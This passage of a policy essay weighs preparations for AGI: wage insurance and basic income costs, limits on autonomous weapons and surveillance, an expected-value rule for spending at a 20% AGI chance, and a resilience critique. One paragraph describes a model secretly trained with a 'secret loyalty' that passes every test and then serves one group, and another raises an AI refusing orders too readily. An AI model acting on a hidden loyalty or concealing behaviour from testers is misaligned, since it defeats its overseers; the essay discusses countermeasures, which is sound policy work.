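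These findings can all be true, because employers may hire fewer beginners before they dismiss anyone, and a fall in employment among young workers in a few occupations barely shows in national figures. All three studies also describe AI much weaker than AGI, so they are of little use for predicting what AGI would do. Amodei wants governments to track job losses more closely. A draft bill from June 2026 would support research on AI's effects on work, according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

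Amodei discusses four main ways to support people:

| Policy | How it works | When it helps most | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | Makes up the difference when someone has to take a lower-paid job | Other jobs exist but pay less | Doesn't help people who can't find a job |
| Retention incentives | Give employers tax breaks for avoiding layoffs | The shock is sudden or temporary | Pay for some jobs that employers would have kept anyway |
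| Universal basic income | Pays everyone a regular sum | Demand for human labor falls permanently | Costs a great deal even if most people still have jobs |
| Universal capital accounts | Give everyone investments | Income shifts from workers to owners | Pay little unless the accounts are very large |

Paying each of roughly 270 million American adults $1,000 a month would cost more than $3 trillion a year, about a tenth of the economy. To receive the same income from a capital account that paid out 4% a year, each adult would need $300,000 in it. Accounts that start small would therefore take decades to replace wages.

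Amodei thinks rapid growth could pay for long-term support, through taxes on AI companies or on capital gains. He may be right if AGI makes the economy grow much faster, but people could lose their jobs before the revenue arrives.

Governments can pay people quickly. In 2020 the United States began sending pandemic relief payments within about three weeks of passing the law. But Congress gave unemployed people a flat $600 a week, partly because many states' old computer systems couldn't easily calculate a share of each person's former wages. Wage insurance requires this kind of calculation, so these systems are worth fixing before the money is needed.

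### Preventing a seizure of power

Because AI could replace many of the people a coup normally needs, Amodei wants courts and legislatures, as well as commanders, to oversee autonomous weapons, and he would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous ones. He would also stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as good as the government's. He thinks AI companies need limits too, although he runs one, Anthropic.

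Rules for the models might also help. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask what an AI should do if it is instructed to obey both the Constitution and the president, and the president orders something that may be unconstitutional. Developers need to decide in advance how sure the AI must be before it refuses, because an AI that refuses too easily would be settling constitutional questions that nobody gave it the authority to decide.

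Such rules are useless if somebody has secretly trained the model to serve their own interests. A model with this kind of "secret loyalty" could behave normally in every test and then help one person or group at a crucial moment. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes voluntary federal standards against such tampering, with three levels of protection, the highest of which is meant to guard against the most capable states. But security against outsiders can't stop a chief executive who orders the tampering. To prevent that, a company needs several people with the power to block changes to a model, and outsiders who can inspect its training.

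Little of this exists in law. Writing the rules might take only months, but the politics will probably get harder. Today almost everyone in the United States would agree that no small group should control the government. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that once it becomes clear who could gain that power, those people will do more to resist limits on it.

### What is worth paying for at a 20% chance?

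Suppose a government thinks there is a 20% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. A preparation that costs *C* is worth *B* if AGI arrives by then and *b* if it doesn't. It is worthwhile if

0.2*B* + 0.8*b* > *C*.

A measure that would recover more of its cost even if AGI did not arrive needs to deliver less benefit if it does arrive to justify the expense. The last column assumes only a 5% chance that AGI arrives.

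| Share of cost recovered without AGI | Value needed if AGI arrives, at a 20% chance | At a 5% chance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 times the cost | 20 times |
| Half | 3 times | 10.5 times |
| 80% | 1.8 times | 4.8 times |
| All | Equal to the cost | Equal to the cost |

Most of the preparations above would be useful without AGI:

| Measure | If AGI doesn't arrive by 2029 | What is wasted |
|---|---|---|
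| Government AI experts | They test ordinary models | Very little |
| New encryption | It protects data from quantum computers | Very little |
| Emergency plans | They cover AI accidents that already happen | Some exercises for extreme cases |
| Biological defenses | They help against natural outbreaks | Stockpiles that expire |
| Wage insurance | It helps people who lose work for other reasons | Some administration |
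| Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons | They protect civil liberties | Some lawful uses of the technology |
| SL5 buildings and chips | They protect less valuable models | Much of the extra cost |
| A basic income that starts now | It reduces poverty | Most of the spending, if its only purpose was to replace lost wages |

A government can reduce the waste by paying at first only for the parts that take years. Suppose full SL5 protection costs 100, of which 20 is for designs and sites, and there is a 20% chance that AGI will look close. If the government spends 20 now and the other 80 only if that happens, the expected cost is 20 + 0.2 × 80, or 36. This works only if the warning leaves enough time for the remaining work, and false alarms would raise the cost. A government could prepare a basic income the same way, by building the payment system now and starting payments only if employment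 falls by a set amount.

The nine recommendations in CNAS's August 2026 study also vary in how much they depend on AGI. With or without AGI, Washington would benefit from tracking the inputs to advanced AI, cushioning its effects on society, and discussing it with allies and China. CNAS also wants to keep American technology from aiding Chinese AI, limit the spread of authoritarian digital infrastructure, and offer other countries alternatives compatible with democracy, all of which make sense in ordinary competition too. Two recommendations make sense only if AGI is a real possibility: rehearsing how the United States might stop China from building it, and preparing to copy or steal it if China gets there first. A rehearsal is cheap but could alarm Beijing if it became known. The remaining recommendation, to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI, is a reasonable summary of the 20% example.

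### The case for general resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor would object to starting with a probability of AGI. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organizations take a long time to adopt new technology. They think estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe are too unreliable to guide policy. They prefer policies that make society more resilient to many kinds of shocks, including ones nobody has predicted.

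An influenza pandemic topped Britain's list of risks from 2008 to 2020, but Mengesha and colleagues note that planners did not anticipate that people without symptoms could spread COVID-19. A plan built around one version of AGI could fail in the same way if AGI took a different form.

Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that some plans for superintelligence would make society more fragile. If governments let only a few companies have powerful AI, a single failure or theft could do more damage, and fewer defenders would have good tools. This is a serious objection to merging all AI development into one project, but a weaker objection to protecting each company's models, which can be done without reducing the number of companies.

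The two sides disagree less than it seems about most of the spending. Encryption, disease monitoring and government expertise are worth paying for whether the chance of AGI is 5% or 50%. The disagreement is mainly about slow, expensive measures such as SL5. Governments can wait for clearer signs of danger if AI advances gradually. But if AI starts to speed up AI research, those signs may appear only months before the danger does, which is too little time to build a secure data center or redesign a chip.
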